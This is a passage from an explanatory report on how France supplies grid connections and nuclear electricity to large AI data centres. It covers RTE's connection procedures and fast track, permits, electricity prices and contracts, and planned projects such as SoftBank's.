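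In December 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, tested this in Britain with the grid company National Grid, the cloud company Nebius and the software firm Emerald AI. They sent an AI cluster more than 200 power targets, some without warning. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* reports that the cluster met every target and cut its power by up to 40% in under a minute, while high-priority jobs kept their promised level of service. But the cluster was small, and the team had taken it out of normal production for the test. An earlier field test at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, cut power by 25% during peak demand without lowering computing quality, according to Latitude Media.

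If 10 GW of French data centres could do the same, they would free 2.5 to 4 GW at the winter peak, roughly what two or three large reactors supply. Little computing would be lost, since cutting power by 25% for 100 hours a year would reduce a site's annual electricity use by less than 0.3%. Even an owner of very expensive chips might accept that in return for an earlier connection or a lower bill.

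Nobody has yet shown that this works across several gigawatts. EPRI planned a test on nearly 100 MW for late 2026. Cold spells could also be a problem because they can last a week or more. Some AI jobs can wait until the evening peak has passed, but a company racing competitors to train a new model may refuse to slow down for days.

Batteries would let a site keep computing while taking less from the grid. Data centres drawing 10 GW would need 10 GWh of storage to halve their draw for two hours. The batteries could recharge overnight, when demand is lower, so they suit a short evening peak much better than a week in which electricity is scarce day and night.

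Most large data centres also have backup generators, usually diesel, which can run for as long as they have fuel. Using them for a few dozen hours a year could relieve the grid when it is most strained. But they would burn oil at sites that France has promoted for their clean electricity, and their exhaust would affect people living nearby.

France has a site in the EPRI programme, the Data4 campus at Marcoussis, south of Paris. The trial there examines how a data centre responds to power-quality problems such as voltage disturbances, according to EPRI Journal (2025). It was not designed to measure how much computing a French site could postpone on a cold evening.

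## How does a large data centre get a permit and a grid connection?

A company that wants to build a large data centre in France needs a grid connection, a building permit and usually an environmental permit. Getting the connection can take longer than obtaining the permits and building the site. In the most saturated parts of the Paris region, operators wait up to nine years to be connected, according to the region's planning agency, the Institut Paris Région, cited by the French technology site Clubic (Loupia, 2026).

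### From request to power

The developer first looks for land. A data centre may not own or operate public power lines in France, so investors need to secure a site early, near an RTE or Enedis substation with enough capacity, according to *Securing Network Access* by the law firm Slaughter and May. (A substation changes the voltage of electricity and sends it on to users.) RTE runs a website that shows how much power it has already allocated to planned projects. In July 2026, RTE was considering a more detailed map of the capacity still available, according to *Délibération n°2026-173* (2026), a decision by the French energy regulator, CRE.

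The developer can then ask RTE for an exploratory study. Within six weeks, RTE assesses whether a connection is feasible and gives a non-binding estimate of its cost and timetable. To apply formally, the developer requests a "technical and financial offer". RTE has three months from receiving a complete file to send this binding offer, which describes the connection, its cost and its timetable. These deadlines come from CRE's *Délibération n°2025-193* (2025), which approved the current procedure.

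The developer must also pay RTE a flat fee with its application. RTE proposed the fee in a revision of its procedure, which the regulator, CRE, approved in June 2024 (*Délibération n°2024-96*, 2024).

A developer enters the queue by accepting RTE's offer. RTE then carries out detailed studies while the developer applies for its permits. At least three months before RTE is due to send the connection agreement, the developer must show that it has the building and environmental permits its project needs. It must also justify the power it requested with an official document or the manufacturer's data. If it cannot explain a discrepancy, RTE limits the connection to 125% of the justified power. A developer that asked for 200 MW but could justify only 120 MW would get 150 MW.

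Since August 2025 a developer has also been able to ask for its power in four steps over ten years, which suits data centres because they fill up slowly. The first step must be at least 10% but less than half of the final power, and by the fifth year the site must have at least 40%. A 400 MW data centre could start with 40 MW if it reached 160 MW by year five. RTE can plan its works around these steps instead of preparing to supply the full 400 MW from the first day.

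Construction can begin once both sides have signed the agreement. According to RTE's *Procédure de traitement des demandes de raccordement au Réseau Public de Transport* (2026), RTE's contractors usually build the connection, though the developer may do some of the work, and RTE sets the tests that the finished installation must pass. The developer also signs an operating agreement and a grid access contract. The procedure sets no general time limit for construction, because one site may need only a short link to a strong substation next door, while another may have to wait for new lines many kilometres away.

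When several projects need the same new equipment, RTE can build it for all of them and split the cost. Each user pays for the capacity it takes, at a rate equal to the total cost of the studies and works divided by the capacity they create. CRE's *Délibération n° 2026-99* (2026) explains this method for a scheme at Port-la-Nouvelle on the Mediterranean coast. If a scheme cost €200 million and created 1,000 MW, a 150 MW data centre would pay €30 million. CRE has also approved shared works, begun ahead of demand, for the industrial area of Fos-Lavéra near Marseille.

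Sharing can delay individual projects at first, since RTE may suspend new applications in an area for up to eight months while it studies a joint scheme. If too few users come forward, everyone who pays the network tariff will probably bear part of the cost. According to AtmoGreen Studio's *Data centers en Île-de-France*, the Paris region's elected council objects to spreading connection costs through that tariff and wants data centre operators to pay all their network costs, which would require a change in the law.

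### Why a national surplus does not guarantee a connection

France can export 10 GW and still be unable to supply another 100 MW to a particular suburb. Every line and transformer has a maximum load, and RTE must leave some of that capacity unused so that the rest of the grid can cope when one piece of equipment fails. *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), by the French energy and climate think tank The Shift Project, warns that an annual surplus does not guarantee connection capacity in each area or electricity at every moment.

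Connecting a data centre could increase local emissions even while France as a whole is exporting low-carbon electricity. This could happen in the industrial area around Fos and Berre, near Marseille. A diagram prepared for a public debate there, *Schéma de principe de la démarche de priorisation des raccordements* (2025), separates the capacity available now from the capacity that RTE could add. RTE could provide some of the extra capacity by strengthening the grid and running the region's fossil-fuelled power stations harder.

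The diagram also includes capacity that RTE can offer only to flexible users, who must cut back on the rare occasions when other users all draw their full power at once. A data centre that can postpone some of its computing might be able to connect years earlier this way.

The Paris region has about 64% of the electrical capacity of French data centres, and the Institut Paris Région thinks the region's capacity could grow almost sixfold by 2035, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), which summarises a Le Monde article. Raby (2026) reports in *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France* that the institute expects 6.5 to 8 GW by 2040. Operators want to be near their customers and each other, but finding room for new lines and substations in a dense city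 is slow and difficult.

The institute blames the nine-year waits on "phantom projects" as well as a lack of equipment. These projects hold places in RTE's queue but may never be built. According to UFE, the French electricity industry association, RTE describes the saturation of the connection system as "contractual". The contracts RTE has signed use up the capacity even where the lines still have room, so later applicants face delays or limits on the power they can draw.

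Building new lines to relieve an overloaded grid takes years, but RTE can free capacity held by a phantom project as soon as it has the right to cancel the contract. The institute's findings do not show how much of the nine-year wait is due to each cause. Nine years is also the longest wait in the worst-affected areas, so it is a poor guide to waits elsewhere in France.

### How long is the queue?

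Connection rights for data centres, meaning grid capacity that RTE has reserved for them by contract, rose from about 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), a news site's report on the Shift Project's analysis. Even if developers built every site, the sites would probably draw much less than 21 GW on average because their load factors are low.

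More than 200 projects, totalling about 33 GW, were waiting for a connection to the high-voltage grid in October 2026, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*. They include steelworks, battery factories and hydrogen plants as well as data centres. If the 33 GW and the 21 GW for data centres were counted in the same way, data centres would account for nearly two thirds of the queue, and they could be holding capacity that factories need to stop using fossil fuels.

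RTE's *SDDR 2025 principales orientations* (2025), a summary of its long-term grid plan, gives an older figure of 21 GW for the connection rights granted by February 2025. That figure covers industrial projects of every kind, not only data centres. RTE calculated at the time that industry, hydrogen and data centres would together use about 310 TWh a year if existing sites kept up their consumption and every applicant ran at full power. The government's draft energy plan had allowed 180 TWh for them in 2030. RTE judged that projects accounting for several of the 21 GW had little chance of going ahead on schedule.

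A developer has good reasons to apply for more grid capacity than it needs. It may apply at several sites and build only at the one that connects first, or it may hope to sell a site whose value depends largely on its connection contract. It also has little reason to withdraw when a project stalls, since it may have to wait years for another place in the queue.

### From "first come" to "first ready"

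RTE has traditionally handled connection requests in the order they arrived, so a factory with a finished design could wait behind a data centre that was only a proposal. The planned rule, "first ready, first served", would give priority to projects that are further advanced.

Part of this change has already taken effect. Since 29 June 2026, every project in the queue has had to show evidence of progress to keep its place, including projects that accepted RTE's offer before the rule existed. Developers must also update RTE each year on their expected dates for investment decisions, permits and construction. The rules that will fully change the order of priority are expected in early 2027. RTE consulted the industry on them between January and March 2026 and was holding a final round of discussions in October.

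The tests of readiness under discussion include control of the land, financial guarantees and the first orders for equipment. RTE also asked whether a building permit should count as the decisive step. The industrial federation France Industrie supported a shorter list of acceptable documents, which would make it harder to present a stalled project as active. In its reply, *Consultation publique RTE sur la Refonte du Raccordement des clients* (2026), it also called for a ban on transferring connection contracts at a profit. UFE backed the reform too, provided the criteria are objective.

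The hardest question is how to treat existing projects. RTE suggested that the new order might apply only to projects that have not reached a certain milestone. Exempting many projects would leave much of the current queue in place, but companies that have spent money counting on a connection date could reasonably complain if RTE moved them back.

The tests may also be circular, because a bank may refuse to finance a data centre that has no firm connection date, while RTE may want to see the finance before it gives one. This would favour large companies that can pay for land and equipment themselves. A building permit is a fairer test for smaller companies because it costs much less than a data centre, but it makes a developer's timetable depend on how quickly the local authorities work.

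Being ready first also doesn't make a project more valuable to the country. The Paris region's council supports the reform but wants priority to reflect each project's benefits to the area. In May 2026 the Groupe de travail numérique recommended strengthening "first ready, first served" and building shared connections ahead of demand. Under the procedure described for Fos and Berre, RTE already asks the prefect, the state's representative in the region, to rank projects when requests exceed capacity and at least one project cannot connect within five years.

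### The fast track

In May 2025 France created a separate grid-connection procedure for very large users, including AI data centres. It covers sites of 400 MW to 1 GW that connect directly to the 400-kilovolt grid, the highest voltage in France. The first connections are due in 2028 or 2029 (CRE, *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement*, 2025).

The state chooses the sites after RTE confirms that a rapid connection is possible and the land manager confirms that the land is available. Each site needs several dozen hectares close to a 400-kilovolt line, where RTE can supply a lot of power quickly. The 35 sites that Macron advertised in February 2025 therefore do not qualify automatically. The land manager then picks the developer, possibly without a competition. CRE's *Délibération n°2025-120* (2025) sets out the stages and payments shown below.

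| Stage | Time allowed | What the developer pays or guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| RTE reserves capacity while the land manager picks a project | Nine months, plus three at most | A bank guarantee for 10% of the cost of extending the grid to the site |
| The developer signs a connection commitment | On selection | 30% of all connection costs |
| The developer obtains a building permit | 16 months from the commitment | Nothing further |
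| The developer signs the connection agreement | After obtaining the permit | A further 60% |
| RTE makes the connection available | Three to four years overall | The balance |

For a connection costing €100 million, the developer would pay €30 million before it had a building permit. Risking so much money early should discourage speculation. If the developer misses the permit deadline, RTE can end the project after formal notice and release the capacity, unless the state asks to reserve that capacity for someone else. But the regulator asked RTE to allow for diligent developers whose permits arrive late.

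RTE can move faster partly because it orders studies, equipment and works early. It also agrees to supply full power before it has finished strengthening the wider grid. If nearby lines become overloaded in the meantime, RTE may have to take costly measures, such as paying power stations in different places to change their output. The developer pays a "capacity" charge to cover these costs.

The fast track does not displace projects that have already accepted an offer from RTE. Nearby developers still awaiting an offer are at a disadvantage, because RTE treats the capacity reserved for the state's site as already taken. Some respondents to RTE's consultation asked for clearer rules on how the state chooses sites. The regulator answered that the choice falls outside the connection procedure, so its approval does not guarantee that the state picked the best sites.

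The port of Dunkirk appears to be following this procedure for a 700 MW site it is offering. RTE's *Engagement de raccordement* (February 2026), a model commitment, calls the other party a "candidate", which suggests that the port wanted several companies to compete for the land.

RTE may also supply some of a very large site's power through a temporary link to an existing 400-kilovolt line while it builds the permanent connection. A draft ministerial order would allow such links to carry up to 240 MW for three to five years. In its March 2026 opinion on the draft, the regulator, CRE, agreed that links above 120 MW should only ever be temporary (*Délibération n°2026-55*). Since a new data centre rarely needs its full power at first, 240 MW could be enough to run it for several years.

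To save developers time, EDF is offering its own land, an idea it announced at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In November 2026 it was setting up a property unit mainly to convert former fossil-fuelled power station sites for data centres, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026). Much of this land will therefore be at closed coal, oil or gas plants rather than beside reactors. Old power stations are promising sites because the strong lines built to carry their output away may also be able to bring electricity in.

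### Building and environmental permits

The mayor normally issues building permits in France, following a land-use plan adopted by the local council or a group of councils. Large data centres also tend to fall under the environmental rules for industrial sites, known as ICPE, largely because of their backup generators and the fuel stored for them. The Groupe de travail numérique wants the authorities to adapt how they apply these rules to data centres. One difficulty is that a permit application describes particular equipment, while a developer may add computer rooms and change the equipment over many years.

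The state can take over some local decisions if it declares a development a "project of major national interest" by decree. The green industry law of October 2023 created this status for industrial projects that matter to the ecological transition or to national sovereignty. The government sought to extend the status to very large data centres in its economic simplification bill, presented in April 2024.

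Under this status, the prefect decides on the building permit instead of the mayor. If the local plan does not allow the project, the state can itself start the procedure to change the plan. The councils can give their opinion, but they can no longer stop the project by refusing to rezone the land. The decree can also recognise an overriding public interest, which is one of the conditions for permission to disturb protected species. Without that recognition, opponents could contest in court whether the project meets this condition after the developer had obtained its permits.

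The status could help a data centre connect sooner if RTE uses building permits to judge whether projects are ready, since a project with a faster permit would then move up the queue. It does not exempt a project from needing an environmental permit or add grid capacity.

The Senate has passed a separate bill to regulate where data centres can be built, the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’implantation des centres de données* (2026). When the bill went to the Assemblée nationale on 26 March 2026, it had no legal force and was awaiting examination by the economic affairs committee.

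### Local objections

People who live near a planned data centre often object to the loss of farmland, the water used for cooling, and noise from fans and generators. They also point out that a data centre, once built, employs few people for its size. These objections are stronger for AI campuses because a single fast-track site can cover several dozen hectares.

In Fouju, a village in Seine-et-Marne south-east of Paris, environmental groups have brought six legal appeals against a planned campus of up to 1.4 GW, according to Le Fil IA. That is almost twice the combined connection capacity of all the dedicated data centres on RTE's grid at the end of 2025. Under the ordinary procedure, a developer whose permits are being challenged in court can suspend its connection request, so it need not lose its place in the queue. But an appeal may still delay the project long enough to worry investors.

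Developers commonly reply that closed cooling circuits reuse the same water and that their sites bring construction work and tax revenue. Closed circuits do use less water than evaporative cooling, but they generally need more electricity, especially in hot weather. Permit conditions can reduce noise, which depends mostly on the site's design and how often operators test the generators. The shortage of permanent jobs is harder to fix through design, because computing equipment needs few people to run it.

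Another common reply is that data centres can heat nearby buildings. One already heats the Olympic aquatic centre in Saint-Denis, just north of Paris, and the regional council wants this to become standard practice. It also wants operators to limit water use and pollution from their generators. Reusing heat works well in a city, but nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a campus drawing hundreds of megawatts would produce far more than a village could use.

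The state's case rests mainly on national interests, such as less dependence on foreign computing, which are little comfort to people who live beside the site. The Groupe de travail numérique accepts that growth must be sustainable and acceptable to the public. Marquet (2026) is more critical in *D’invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d’aménagement pour les centres de données*, a presentation at the engineering school Mines Paris. He describes French policy as an effort to attract investors without any thought for planning, and notes that discussions between RTE and private companies strongly influence where data centres go.

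Marquet argues that projects of this size raise democratic questions that nobody has yet dealt with. One large project in the Paris region did have a voluntary public consultation, held with the national commission for public debate from 12 October to 23 November 2025. But residents were discussing a project that RTE, the grid operator, had already included in its connection strategy.

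## What do data centres pay for French nuclear electricity?

A data centre in France pays roughly the market price for its electricity, which averaged €61 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2025, plus grid charges and tax. There is no special nuclear tariff for AI companies. Large users can buy a share of the reactors' output at a price based on EDF's costs, but the energy regulator, CRE, puts those costs close to the market price, so the main benefit of such a contract is a stable price.

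### What "nuclear-powered" means

A data centre on the public grid uses the same mix of electricity as the homes and factories nearby, with no direct line from a reactor, and it keeps running when any one reactor shuts down. An operator that calls such a site in France "nuclear-powered" may have a contract with EDF, or may simply mean that France gets most of its electricity from reactors.

Companies often support such claims with guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is an electronic certificate showing that a particular type of plant fed one megawatt-hour into the grid. The certificate's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. When a user claims that megawatt-hour, the registry cancels the certificate so that nobody else can claim the same electricity.

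The certificate doesn't show that the plant was running when the data centre used the power, or that anyone generated more electricity because of the purchase. EDF's existing reactors would usually have produced the same amount without it. If data centres buy the nuclear certificates, other users have fewer left to claim, and the country's emissions stay the same.

### The market since regulated access ended

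Until 31 December 2025, a scheme called ARENH required EDF to sell some of its nuclear output cheaply to competing suppliers. The limit was 100 TWh a year, about a quarter of nuclear production, according to Enerdata's *France's CRE releases new assessments*. The French association newsletter *De l'ARENH (Accès Régulé à l'Electricité Nucléaire Historique) au VNU* (GAENA, 2026) says the price had been €42 per MWh since 2012. Data centres could benefit if their supplier passed on the saving.

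EDF can now sell all its nuclear output at market prices, but the state taxes part of this revenue when prices are high. The government and EDF agreed the outline of this system in November 2023, and it became law in February 2025 (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). The tax takes 50% of EDF's nuclear revenue above a first threshold and 90% above a second (CRE, 2026). Electricity suppliers pass the money on to users as a bill reduction called the universal nuclear payment (VNU).

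The government set the thresholds at €78 and €110 per MWh. The lower one had to be €5 to €25 above the full cost of nuclear production, and the upper one €35 to €55 above it. CRE (2025) put that cost at €60.3 per MWh for 2026 to 2028, in 2026 euros. EDF can therefore earn a good deal more than its costs before users get anything back.

If EDF earned an average of €90 per MWh on 360 TWh of nuclear output, the state would take half of the €12 above the threshold, or €6 per MWh, and raise about €2.2 billion. Spread over all French consumption, that would cut bills by about €5 per MWh. If the average price were €120 per MWh, the tax would be €25 per MWh.

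Neither case is close at present. In its *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l'énergie du 26 février 2026* (2026), CRE estimated EDF's nuclear revenue for 2026 at €66.08 per MWh, so it proposed a refund of zero. In *La Commission de régulation de l'énergie communique sa première estimation des revenus* (2026), CRE gave a lower first estimate of €60.94 for 2027, but warned that the figure was very uncertain so far ahead. At that price EDF would do little more than cover its full costs. A data centre that pays the market price therefore gets no discount on nuclear electricity, but pays little more than it costs to produce.

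The new system protects buyers less than the old one. If EDF's average revenue rose from €61 to €78, buyers would pay the whole increase. The refund also depends on EDF's average revenue over a year, so a data centre that bought when prices were high could pay far more than €78 and still get no refund.

A data centre can limit that risk by choosing how it buys electricity. Spot market prices change throughout the day. A forward purchase fixes the price of electricity delivered in a later month or year, so the data centre's costs are predictable, but it gains nothing if prices fall. EDF also sells medium-term contracts that cover several years. A company can sign a contract for a decade or more with a wind or solar farm, or through a nuclear production allocation contract (CAPN) with EDF.

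### How a nuclear allocation contract works

The buyer of a CAPN pays a share of the reactor fleet's costs and receives the same share of its output. A 100 MW contract covers about 0.16% of the fleet's 61,370 MW, which excludes the new reactor at Flamanville. These terms come from EDF's presentation *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) pour la commercialisation de contrats d'allocation* (July 2025).

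The buyer pays an initial contribution in full when it signs, at a set price per kilowatt. EDF planned to set this price by auction, with bids rising from a starting price. It now takes applications through an open window instead, but still requires an advance payment.

The buyer then pays a monthly bill. A fixed amount per megawatt covers its share of operation, maintenance and investment, and the buyer owes this even if the reactors produce little. A charge per megawatt-hour covers fuel, including dealing with it after use. EDF also charges a flat annual management fee. The monthly bills rely on forecasts, so EDF corrects them at the end of the year to match its actual costs. If maintenance costs more than expected, the buyer pays its share of the overrun, but it may audit the costs.

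Before each month, EDF forecasts the fleet's output for each week. It then delivers the buyer's share of that forecast whatever the reactors produce, so a sudden reactor fault doesn't reduce that month's delivery. After the end of the year, EDF and the buyer settle the difference between the buyer's share of forecast and actual output in cash at spot prices.

The buyer bears much of the risk of reactor outages, but it receives a share of the whole fleet's output, so a fault in one reactor has little effect. Losing a 1.3 GW reactor for a year would remove about 2% of the fleet's capacity. A fault in many reactors at once would be more serious. If annual output fell from 360 to 310 TWh, a buyer with a 100 MW contract would lose about 81 GWh. Replacing that electricity would cost €5 million at €61 per MWh, or €20 million at €250, and prices tend to be high when many reactors are down.

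The contract limits that loss. If the fleet's annual output falls below about 310 TWh, EDF bears the cost of the further shortfall, and if output exceeds about 410 TWh, EDF keeps the extra gain. French reactors produced only about 279 TWh in 2022, so the floor would have mattered a great deal that year. But the calculation excludes production lost through events that are not EDF's responsibility, so buyers are only partly protected.

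A 100 MW contract supplies less than 100 MW on average because the fleet never runs at full power all year. It would supply an average of about 67 MW if the fleet generated 360 TWh that year. A data centre drawing a constant 100 MW would then need a contract for about 150 MW to cover its annual use. It would still have to buy extra electricity in some weeks and sell its surplus in others.

EDF proposed terms of 10 or 15 years for the auction. The buyer can resell the electricity freely and receives the nuclear guarantees of origin for a fee that covers EDF's administrative costs. It also gets a share of what EDF earns by helping to secure the grid's supply. (It must promise not to behave in ways that could harm the image of nuclear energy.)

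The right to resell means that the cost to a data centre of using electricity depends on the spot price. Even if its contract works out at €55 per MWh, using a megawatt-hour when the spot price is €150 means giving up €150. A site that can postpone some computing could make money by selling its share on a cold evening.

EDF does not publish what buyers pay. CRE's estimate of €60.3 per megawatt-hour is a useful guide to the fleet's full cost, but the price also depends on the initial contribution and on how much the reactors produce. Most of the costs are fixed, so each megawatt-hour costs more when the reactors produce less.

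### Who has signed

In September 2025 Data4 became the first data centre operator in France to sign a CAPN. According to Data4 (2025), the contract gives it 40 MW of nuclear capacity for twelve years from 2026, or around 230 GWh a year. This averages only 26 MW, and is less than a fifth of Bruno Lafitte's figure for Data4's 250 MW campus. Data4 also buys solar and wind power.

Industrial companies have signed for much more. TotalEnergies agreed in March 2026 to take about 400 MW for twelve years from 2028, according to ChemXplore's *TotalEnergies and EDF agree 12‑year nuclear supply for French refining and chemicals* (2026). That would cover about 60% of the needs of its French refineries and chemical plants. In July, EDF (2026) announced a ten-year contract for about 150 MW with H4 Marseille Fos, which plans to start making synthetic aviation fuel in 2032.

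EDF is offering 1,800 MW through the open window, for delivery from January 2027. It expects this to supply about 10.6 TWh a year, an average of 1.2 GW. Any user that needs more than 7 GWh a year can apply, as can electricity suppliers and producers from across Europe, so data centres will face plenty of competition. Even if data centres bought all of it, they would have less than half of what SoftBank's sites would use running constantly at the 3 GW Macron said France had guaranteed. Unless EDF offers more, most large AI sites will have to buy much of their electricity in other ways.

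### A bill for a 100 MW site

A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh, so each extra euro per megawatt-hour adds €876,000 to its annual bill. At the average French spot price in 2025, its energy would cost €53 million a year.

Grid charges are harder to estimate because large users can get a discount. Some data centres connected directly to RTE's grid qualify for a reduction of up to 81%, which saves eligible users €15 to €20 per MWh, according to *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), the report of the Groupe de travail numérique. If those savings come from the maximum discount, the full charge is about €19 to €25, and the discounted charge about €4 to €5. The table uses €22 and €4.

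Data centres that meet certain environmental criteria pay a reduced electricity tax of €10 per MWh.

| | Full grid charge | Largest grid discount |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, at €61 per MWh | €53.4 million | €53.4 million |
| Grid charge, at about €22 or €4 | €19.3 million | €3.5 million |
| Electricity tax, at €10 | €8.8 million | €8.8 million |
| Total per year | €81.5 million | €65.7 million |
| Total per MWh | €93 | €75 |

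The table leaves out the supplier's margin, the cost of securing enough capacity for winter and the developer's payment for its connection. Its figures are for a full site. Grid charges depend partly on the power a site has contracted, so a half-empty data centre pays more per megawatt-hour. It may also struggle to qualify for a discount designed for large, steady users.

The Groupe de travail numérique wants to cut the electricity tax to €3 per MWh, the rate for other industries that are sensitive to electricity prices. This would save the 100 MW site another €6 million a year. The group argues that data centres already legally belong to this category and pay more tax overall in France than in other European countries. The government has cited pressure on its budget, and the measure would reduce its tax revenue at least in the short term.

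Other grid users pay for the grid discount. A discount of €15 to €20 per MWh for one 100 MW site would shift €13 million to €18 million a year onto them. The law requires the site to pay at least the grid costs that can be traced directly to it, but households could still reasonably object to covering part of an AI company's share of the wider network's costs.

The same site would have paid €4.4 million more for its energy in Spain, where the spot price averaged €66 in 2025, according to RTE. That difference is much smaller than the value of the French grid discount. Spanish electricity was also cheaper than French from January to May and again in November. In Italy, where the spot price averaged €116, the energy would have cost €48 million more than in France.

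Germany's average price was between Spain's and Switzerland's, and Switzerland's was more than €40 above France's. A German site therefore paid at least €5 per MWh more for its energy than a French one, and possibly several times that. These are wholesale prices, so taxes, grid charges and discounts could narrow or widen the gap.

Cheaper electricity may not decide where a company builds. The Groupe de travail numérique treats the price of electricity as one factor alongside land, permits and the wait for a grid connection. An AI developer with expensive chips ready to install could lose more from a year's delay than it would save on electricity.

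### What an export is worth

France's net electricity exports in 2025 were worth €5.4 billion at French prices, an average of €59 per MWh. At prices in the importing countries, they were worth around €9 billion, or €101.5 per MWh.

The figures differ because there are not enough lines between the countries. Traders send electricity from France to Italy until the lines are full, and the Italian price stays higher. If the lines had unlimited capacity, traders would send more until prices in the two countries were almost equal.

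EDF receives the French price for the electricity it exports, not the higher price abroad. When a megawatt-hour costs €61 in France and €116 in Italy, the French producer gets €61 and the Italian buyer pays €116. The €55 difference, called congestion revenue, goes to the companies that own the line, usually split equally between RTE and the neighbouring grid operator. European rules require grid operators to use this money mainly to maintain and expand cross-border capacity, or to lower grid charges, so French users get some of it back indirectly.

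EDF earns more by selling to a French data centre than by exporting whenever the data centre pays more than the French market price in the same hours, which averaged about €59 per MWh in 2025. When reactors would otherwise reduce output for lack of buyers, EDF gains from any price above their running costs. It might also accept slightly less from a customer that pays in advance and stays for twelve years. But if EDF sold most of its output for much less than €60 per MWh, it would not cover the fleet's full costs.

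France as a whole can lose more than EDF does. If the country receives half of the €42.50 gap between the two export values, an exported megawatt-hour brings in about €80. The same megawatt-hour sold to a data centre brings in €71, of which €61 is for energy and €10 is tax. France would then gain only if the jobs, other taxes and computing capacity were worth at least €9 per MWh, or about €8 million a year for the 100 MW site.

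That threshold is probably too high for a single site. If French demand rises by 100 MW, cross-border lines that are already full will usually stay full. The drop in exports will mostly be on borders where the lines still have room and prices on the two sides are close, so France loses little more than the French price. But several gigawatts of new data centres could free up lines that are now full and reduce congestion revenue, and would also affect wholesale prices.

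Prices also vary widely around this average from hour to hour. In 2025, 23% of the exported volume sold for more than €90 per MWh at French prices, compared with less than 1% in a typical year from 2012 to 2020. A data centre that paused some of its work when prices were high would leave EDF more electricity to sell at those prices.

France could also use the electricity to replace imported fuel. Its fossil fuel imports cost €53 billion in 2025, nearly ten times what it earned from electricity exports, and RTE sees the surplus as a chance to reduce that bill. Electric cars and heat pumps can replace oil or gas that France would otherwise buy abroad, whereas a new AI data centre usually adds to the country's energy use.

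## Which data centres are planned, and who will own them?

Foreign investors back most of the large AI data centres planned in France. SoftBank has the biggest plan, for up to 5 GW across the country, starting with 3.1 GW in the north. Emirati, French and American partners plan a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Most of this capacity did not yet exist in early December 2026.

### The SoftBank deal

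On 30 May 2026 SoftBank Group (2026) committed to developing and operating 5 GW of AI data centres in France, at a cost of up to €75 billion. Two days later Macron and Masayoshi Son presented the deal at the Élysée, on the day of Choose France, the government's annual summit at Versailles to attract foreign investors. Macron treated only the first phase as confirmed, which is €45 billion for 3.1 GW in the Hauts-de-France region. He said France had already identified sites for the other €30 billion, but he did not name them.

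Macron and Son had first discussed the idea in early April, during Macron's state visit to Japan, and Macron had challenged Son to be ready by 1 June. Son told the newspaper La Tribune that Macron's personal commitment had impressed him, according to Fortune (2026). Until then SoftBank had invested mainly in the United States, Japan and the rest of Asia.

The first phase has three sites. A joint venture between SoftBank and the French company Sesterce will develop a 1 GW campus at Bosquel, a village in the Somme. SoftBank holds the majority stake, according to an announcement by SoftBank Group (2026). EDF selected SoftBank's project for one of EDF's former industrial sites, at Bouchain. The third site is at Loon-Plage, in the port of Dunkirk. Bouchain and Loon-Plage would together have to provide the first phase's remaining 2.1 GW. SoftBank chose the area partly because it has industrial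 land with grid equipment already in place and is close to undersea cables, according to webhosting.today's *SoftBank pledged €75 billion to build AI data centers in France* (2026).

SoftBank may not yet have secured its Dunkirk site when Macron called the three gigawatts firm. In SoftBank's announcement, the heads of the port and the local council mentioned a competitive tender, still under way, for a data centre in the port's Western Harbour. The tender may have been for the same land, since webhosting.today also places SoftBank's site in the Western Harbour.

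Dunkirk would also get two factories through a partnership with Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. SoftBank would make enclosures in one, and Schneider would assemble power modules in the other. The modules are blocks of electrical equipment that arrive at a data centre ready to install, which shortens the work on site. The factories were an important part of the deal for Macron, because he wants France to make robots and other equipment as well as host computers.

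Macron expected work to start within months and finish between the end of 2029 and mid-2030. SoftBank's date for the first phase is "by 2031". On 10 November 2026 SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France, according to a one-sentence Eastmoney news flash, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), which did not name the site. The project is too big to be Bosquel alone, and it exceeds the 1 GW limit that RTE's fast-track procedure had when it began in 2025. The status may cover more than one site, or concern planning rules instead of the grid.

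If it does concern the grid, the site would get power between November 2029 and November 2030, based on the usual three to four years. That fits Macron's timetable only if little goes wrong. Fast-track status also doesn't grant a building permit.

Financing is also uncertain. SoftBank did not say in its announcement how much of the €45 billion would be its own money and how much it would borrow. Webhosting.today doubts that the company can finance the whole plan and calls the second phase conditional.

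### The other gigawatt-scale projects

The partners at Fouju are MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia. Mistral needs computing power to train its models, so it is an obvious customer too. The campus follows from a pledge by the United Arab Emirates in February 2025 to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in French AI. Early in 2026 the project was still being planned, with construction due to start that year and operation by 2028, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 7 Upcoming Data Centers in France 2026*. The legal appeals against the campus could delay both dates.

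Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, pledged €20 billion in the same month. It owns Data4, the first data centre operator to sign a nuclear contract with EDF. At the end of 2025 Data4 entered exclusive negotiations with the local authority responsible for a site at Escaudain, in northern France. In June 2026 it confirmed that it would build four data centres there, totalling 700 MW and costing €5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. The site would be Data4's largest, but it accounts for only a quarter of Brookfield's pledge.

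Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, announced a 1 GW AI campus in February 2025, with an initial investment of €10 billion. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government, which doesn't oblige the company to build.

| Project | Power | Announced cost | Owners | Intended users | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first phase | 3.1 GW | €45 billion | SoftBank, with Sesterce as minority partner at Bosquel | AI and cloud companies, other businesses, public bodies, researchers | Fast-track status for 1.3 GW, November 2026 |
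| SoftBank, second phase | 1.9 GW | €30 billion | SoftBank | The same | Sites identified but not named |
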